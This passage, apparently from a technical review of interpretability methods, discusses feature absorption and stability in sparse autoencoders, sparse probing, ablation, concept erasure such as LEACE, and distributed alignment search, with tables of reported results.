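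The benchmark also changed the measure of absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that the benchmark calculates how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction, instead of removing features from a running model. The new measure works in every layer and can detect partial absorption, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the contribution.

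Larger dictionaries had clearly more absorption in six of the seven designs. The seventh, the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, became only slightly worse. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train a dictionary of 65,536 features to reproduce the activations as well as possible with only its first 2,048 features, with its first 6,144, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors at all five sizes.

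The word "short" shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary includes the feature for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the "starts with S" feature is unabsorbed, it fires on "short" and leaves only the "short" part unexplained, for a squared error of 1. If it is fully absorbed, it doesn't fire, so both parts are missing and the squared error is 2. The larger error penalizes absorption, which an ordinary autoencoder doesn't do.

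With an average of 40 active features per token on Gemma 2 2B, the results were as follows.

| | Ordinary autoencoder (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues found the same benefit in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features kept the general feature intact and also had the specific one.

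The Matryoshka design also has drawbacks. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that when a dictionary is too small to hold every concept, its general features take on part of the specific ones. The first levels of a Matryoshka autoencoder are small dictionaries, so they have this problem. Hedging adds part of "short" to the encoder weights of the "starts with S" feature, while absorption subtracts part of it. In a small artificial example, the two errors could cancel out if the levels had the right balance, but a balance that works for one pair of concepts may not work for another. *SAEBench* also found that the Matryoshka design lost much of its advantage above 200 active features per token.

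Later designs take other approaches to the problem. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second autoencoder on the first one's directions and penalises any direction that the second can rebuild from a few parts. For example, it would penalise an "Einstein" feature that amounts to "German" plus "physicist". *C²R* (2026) adds a term that rewards consistency between inputs, and reports less absorption than the Matryoshka design and two others on Gemma 2 2B and on a model with about 8 billion parameters.

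These results make it fairly clear that much absorption comes from how researchers train autoencoders, and that they can avoid a lot of it. But the standard absorption score covers only first letters, so a good score does not guarantee that a feature for birds has no gaps. The tester should still look at examples of birds where the candidate feature does not fire and check which other features fire there.

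### Whether two dictionaries contain the same features

If learned features are the network's real components, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

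By this standard, only 42% of 32,768 features were shared on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Yet the feature paired with it in the other dictionary was unrelated.

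The overlap falls as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many active features per input. Paulo and Belrose found that this lowers the overlap too, so size may not account for the whole drop. Designs that reduce absorption don't necessarily solve this problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested training of Matryoshka autoencoders keeps early features general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones appear in every run.

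In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears across autoencoders. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then compared several autoencoder designs with similar numbers of active features.

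| Design | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity, as in the original objective | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained for several values of k at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable design reproduced the activations least accurately. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

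GPT-2 depends more on stable features than on unstable ones. The researchers removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into the model. Because unstable features fire less often, the researchers removed four for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as capital letters or fragments of words, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

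An unstable feature can still be part of a real structure in the activations. Individual features differed between runs, but the unstable features of one dictionary covered nearly the same region of the activations as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

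They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Almost no features were stable, but many still got high scores from the automatic procedure that writes and checks descriptions. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network has learned, and repeating the training is a useful extra check. If a candidate has no counterpart in a second dictionary, the next step is to check whether several features there together cover the same directions and, if so, to test them as a group.

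## Testing a group of units or a direction

When no single unit passes the tests, a group of units or a direction that combines many neurons may still pass. The tests stay the same, but there are many more candidates. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs of neurons, 11.4 billion sets of three and infinitely many directions, so a chance match is even more likely than in the search for a single unit.

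### How many neurons a category needs

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, introduced a method called sparse probing to measure how many neurons a category needs. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that gives a nonzero weight to at most k neurons. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the rule for the category and label a set of inputs, including near misses.
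2. Train a probe on many neurons in one layer. Keep the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, train a new probe on those alone, and repeat with fewer neurons each time until one is left.
3. Calculate each probe's F1 score on new inputs.
4. Find the value of k above which the score stops rising.

If a linear classifier scores 0.95 with one neuron and 0.96 with 256, that one neuron carries nearly all the information about the category that a linear classifier can use. If the score rises from 0.3 with one neuron to 0.9 with 64 and then levels off, the tester should treat about 64 neurons as the candidate. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on over 100 categories in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, reducing the number of neurons from 256 to 1.

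In one example, three neurons in the same layer all fire on the phrase "social security", but each also fires on many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data, because the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron. If each neuron has an activation of 1 when it fires, the sum is 3 for "social security" and usually 1 or less for other text, so a threshold of 2 can separate them.

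But a score that rises with k does not prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female footballers. A model might have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for footballers. Each neuron would have a clear meaning but detect the combined category poorly, while all three together would detect it well. A category such as "athlete" might also be divided among neurons for different sports. Only one of them would then fire on a given athlete, whereas the three "social security" neurons all fire on the same phrase.

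Sparse probing also measures only what information the neurons carry, which the model may not use. Setting one neuron for French to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons. Doing the same in the largest model, which has about 524,000, raised the loss by only 0.2%.

### Removing more and more units

Researchers can test whether a group is necessary by cumulative ablation, which means removing its members one after another and plotting accuracy against the number removed. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by how much information each carried about the class of an image. They then compared the accuracy curves from removing the highest-ranked neurons first, the lowest-ranked first, and neurons in random order. If the ranking reflects importance, accuracy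 should fall fastest when the highest-ranked neurons go first and slowest when the lowest-ranked do.

The order in which neurons are removed matters because neurons can replace one another. Suppose neurons A₁ and A₂ always have the same activation, as do B₁ and B₂, and the network needs one neuron from each pair to label birds. The network loses the ability to label birds after two removals if A₁ and A₂ are removed first, but after three if the order is A₁, B₁, A₂. If the order is random, it takes two removals a third of the time and three otherwise.

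In this example, the smallest sufficient sets contain two neurons, one from each pair, so there are four of them. With ten pairs there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such sets, and no neuron would belong to all of them. Finding one such set therefore does not show that the category is represented only in those neurons.

Ranking neurons one at a time can also miss the smallest set. If the A neurons carry slightly more information than the B neurons, the ranking is A₁, A₂, B₁, B₂. Keeping only the top two would fail, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the network needs three. Removing units greedily, as Zhou and colleagues did for scene classes, avoids some of these mistakes because the tester measures the remaining units again after each removal.

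In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Amjad and colleagues found a simple case in the third hidden layer, where only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify images, and keeping only those 70 barely affected it. The fourth hidden layer, which had 500 neurons, was redundant. The network failed completely only after about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons were removed, yet 100 of them were enough for full accuracy. Reporting only one of these two numbers would give a very incomplete picture of that layer.

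Ranking neurons from different layers together can mislead, as it may have done in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. In a digit network that Amjad and colleagues trained with dropout, removing the least informative neurons first did more damage than removing random ones, because nearly all of them were in the first layer. Within each layer, the more informative neurons mattered more, at least in networks that replace negative totals with zero. Ranking neurons separately in each layer is therefore safer, although the final group may have to include neurons from several layers. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) reports that even very small sets of neurons that steer a model on a task are spread over several attention heads.

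Ranking neurons individually can't identify some groups that represent a concept. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off neurons that indicate the class only through an "exclusive or". Suppose a photograph shows a bird when exactly one of the two is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Each neuron is then on for half the birds and half the other photographs, so neither carries information by itself, but together they determine whether the photograph shows a bird. Sparse probing would also miss this pair, because a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right.

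### Neurons that detect machine-written text

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish machine-written from human text in BERT, an older language model that produces representations of text. They applied sparse probing, patching and removal to the same neurons. They read 768 numbers from each of BERT's 12 layers and call each of these 9,216 numbers a neuron. For each of six text generators, they used 3,750 machine-written and 3,750 human texts.

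One classifier, trained with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, selected 53 to 92 neurons in each run. A second classifier used all 9,216 neurons and distinguished machine-written from human text with 90.5% to 98.8% accuracy, depending on the generator. The researchers then kept the second classifier fixed and copied only the selected neurons' values from machine-written texts into human texts of the same kind, such as news or reviews. They counted how often the classifier's answer changed to "machine". In a separate test, they replaced the selected neurons' values with averages.

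| Generator | Answers changed by patching | Same number of random neurons | Accuracy lost after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 |

Patching the selected neurons changed 10 to 16 times as many answers as patching random ones, but removing them barely affected accuracy for five of the six generators. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is "redundantly distributed". They describe it as partially localised only for Cohere, where removing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with 0.06 points for random neurons. This larger drop may have a simpler explanation: the classifier was already least accurate on Cohere's texts, so more of them were probably close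 calls that a small change could flip. Patching random neurons also changed the most answers for Cohere.

Patching left at least 91% of the answers unchanged, so the claim that the selected neurons are sufficient needs some qualification. In one example, replacing 62 values in a human-written news article raised the classifier's probability of "machine" from 0.7% to 65.4%, but the same round of patching changed only 47 of 750 answers. Better evidence comes from new classifiers trained only on the 45 to 62 neurons per generator that were selected in at least 80% of the runs. These classifiers were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, so the small groups contain most of the information.

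Patching and removal give different results partly because of the methods themselves. As in Khemais's example with two units, replacing a value with the overall average changes the score, on average, by only half as much as patching does. Accuracy also measures only the net change, so answers that removal corrects cancel out answers that it makes wrong.

The selected set is one of several possible sets. Ranking neurons by how well each one separates the texts by itself gave a set of about the same size for GPT-2 (86 neurons compared with 85), but the reported overlap implies that the two sets shared only about 15. The sets for GPT-2 and GPT-4 had no neurons in common, so neither represents machine-written text in general. But neurons chosen without texts from a generator's family transferred fairly well to that family, reaching 86% to 94% of the accuracy of a classifier that used all 9,216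 neurons.

These results, like those from Diera and Scherp's experiment, describe a classifier's answers. The researchers changed only stored activations, so BERT never processed the altered values.

### Features shared by an answer and its reasoning

Testers can also choose a group by when its members are active. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, but this text may not reflect how they reach the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the learned features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after writing out its reasoning. They then took the features active in both cases and removed their contribution from the direct answer. The study covers five models and four sets of questions.

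The next table shows how much the answer's probability dropped, averaged over layers, for two of the models on easy science questions. A drop of 0.92 means 92 percentage points.

| Features removed | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Random unshared features | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Unshared features, matched for the size of the change | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The same number of the most active features | 0.94 | 0.37 |

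The researchers also ran a keep-only test. They replaced all the activity at the answer's position with the contribution of the shared features, and calculated

recovery = (probability with only these features − probability with no activity) / (normal probability − probability with no activity)

Across all five models and three of the question sets, the shared features had an average recovery of 1.05. Random sets of the same size, drawn from all the features active in the direct answer, averaged 0.45. On this evidence the shared features look both necessary and sufficient, but the results varied widely between models. On the science questions, random sets had a recovery of 0.08 in Qwen and 0.92 in Llama.

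The number of active features helps explain this. A direct answer activated about 19 features in Llama, and 13 or 14 of them were shared, so a random set of the same size consisted mostly of shared features. The removal test had too few unshared features for its control, only about five. In Qwen, 51 of 100 active features were shared, so the comparison was much fairer and the result is more convincing.

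The last row of the table shows that removing the most active features did about as much damage as removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter mainly because they are strongly active. The study gives good evidence that the shared features influence the answer in Qwen, but weaker evidence that they matter because they are shared.

### Erasing every linear trace of a concept

A direction is an alternative to a list of units, and the usual way to remove one is a projection, which sets the direction's value to zero. If x is the list of a layer's activations and v is a direction of length 1, the projection is

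x′ = x − (v · x)v

The projection also weakens concepts whose directions overlap with v. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if another direction has length 1 and cosine similarity ρ with v, its squared length after the projection is 1 − ρ². In the earlier example of three concepts on two coordinates, ρ is −0.5, which is why the other concepts' readings fell to 0.75. A more general linear edit can remove one concept and leave the other unchanged, but it has to amplify some of the activity by a factor of at least 1 / √(1 − ρ²). This minimum is about 1.15 when ρ is 0.5 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99.

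Removing one direction may leave the concept readable along others. Suppose two neurons are more active on average for photographs of birds than for other photographs, and a probe uses only the first. Projecting out the probe's direction removes the difference in that neuron, but a new probe can use the second. Iterative nullspace projection deals with this by training a probe, projecting out its direction, and repeating until new probes do no better than a chosen threshold. Each round also removes some unrelated activity, so the total loss grows with the number of rounds.

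LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes all linear information about a concept in one step. Let z be 1 for members of the category and 0 for everything else, let σ be the list of each neuron's covariance with z, let Σ be the matrix of the neurons' covariances with one another, and let μ be their averages. LEACE then computes

x′ = x − σ × [σ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σ · Σ⁻¹σ]

The fraction is a single number whose covariance with z is exactly 1. Multiplying it by σ gives each neuron a correction that has the same covariance with z as the neuron does, so subtracting the correction makes every covariance zero. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) explains that no linear predictor of the concept can then have a lower squared error than a constant guess. LEACE changes the activations least among edits of this kind that have this effect. For a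 two-way concept, such as bird or not, LEACE removes at most one direction, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026).

For example, suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 4 and 1, and each has a covariance of 0.2 with z. If d₁ and d₂ are their activations on the current input minus their averages, LEACE subtracts 0.2d₁ + 0.8d₂ from both neurons. The second neuron gets more weight because it has the same covariance with z but a lower variance. The subtracted amount has a covariance with z of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2, so each neuron is left with zero covariance with z.

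Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared these methods and mean projection in BERT. For each class, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. They erased three grammatical properties of words and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without erasure, its accuracy was 94.1%. The figures in brackets are for erasing the same number of random directions.

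| Method | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

After each of the three methods, a linear probe could barely detect the properties, so the probe's failure alone could not show which method erased them most precisely. For the first two properties, iterative projection made more than 760 projections, although BERT has only 768 numbers per token in each layer. Removing that many random directions would leave almost nothing of the layer, which probably explains why the random control did even more damage. The other two methods removed at most 45 directions, and removing 45 random ones was nearly harmless, so the results of these two methods are good evidence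 that BERT uses the properties to predict words.

As another control, the researchers restored the erased information by adding the correct grammatical labels to the altered activations. Accuracy then rose to about 97% for all three properties with mean projection or LEACE. With iterative projection, it reached only 87% for grammatical role, so that method had also removed other useful information.

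LEACE guarantees only that a linear probe can't read the concept at the layer where it was erased. In the astronomy model, the researchers erased a direction for an object's spatial extent, but within one attention sub-layer a linear probe could read the property almost as well as before. Later computation had rebuilt it from the remaining information. If erasure doesn't change the model's answers, testers should therefore probe later layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

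Non-linear information can be erased too, but doing so destroys more of the representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation. Even linear erasure can remove too much if the concept is correlated with other information the model uses. For example, erasing birds could also remove information about sky.

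### Learning which directions to swap

Erasure tests whether a direction is necessary. Distributed alignment search, which Huang, Wu and colleagues used on *RAVEL*, instead looks for directions that control an answer when the tester patches them. It starts with a hypothesis about the steps the network takes, then searches for directions that represent the result of one step.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a small network receives two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. The hypothesis is that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The table shows the prediction when the tester copies the first pair's result from one run into another.

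| Run | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | match | no match | no |
| Source | no match | match | no |
| Destination with the source's first result | no match | no match | yes |

This test is demanding because both original runs give the answer "no", and so would copying the source's whole representation. The patched answer should be "yes" only if the copied directions contain the result for the first pair and copying them does not change the result for the second.

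The search has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, k, to swap.
2. Rotate the activations from both runs with the same matrix R, so that k of the new coordinates can each combine many neurons.
3. Replace those k coordinates in the destination with their values from the source, and rotate back.
4. Adjust R over many pairs of inputs to make the network's answer match the hypothesis. The network's own weights stay fixed.
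5. Test the final rotation on new pairs.

The score is the share of new pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) calls it interchange intervention accuracy. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than guessing.

### When the search is too flexible

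A rotation is a fairly restricted kind of map, since each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons. The search could also use non-linear maps, which might capture concepts that a network encodes in a more complicated way. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the map, the method can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that the activations in each layer can be set to produce any possible answer.

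A sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. It can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the answer that the hypothesis predicts, and output altered activations that make the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network, so a perfect score would be no evidence that the network computes whether the first pair matches.

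Their experiments show that this problem also occurs in practice. On the task with two pairs, a non-linear map scored over 80% in a network with random weights. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, non-linear maps scored 100% in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

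Restricting the search to rotations is therefore a useful safeguard, but it isn't a complete one. The subspace-patching illusion can occur with a single direction, and a concept that the network encodes non-linearly could escape the search altogether. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no agreed way to decide how complex a map should be. They point out that the same debate about probes was never settled, but it did produce some controls that also apply here:

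- Run the same search on a network with random weights. The trained network should score much higher. Even restricted searches sometimes beat chance on random networks, so 50% is not always the right baseline.
- Run it with arbitrary labels in place of the real category. A high score means that the map can memorise the examples.
- Report the score for maps of increasing complexity. A variable that a rotation can find is better evidence than one that appears only with an elaborate map.

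Testing on new inputs is also necessary, because the theorem does not guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on them. It is not sufficient, though, since Sutter and colleagues measured their high scores on held-out examples. The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in more than exact wording, for instance by using names and sentence patterns absent from the training data.

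A restricted search can also fail, as it should when the hypothesis is wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the digit carried from one column to the next when a model adds four-digit numbers. The researchers built pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. On new problems, the best intervention produced exactly the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The scores were also low on the problems used to choose the intervention (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting to those problems was not the main reason. The model may still represent the carry in another layer or in a non-linear form, but this result does not support the claim that the chosen directions represent it.
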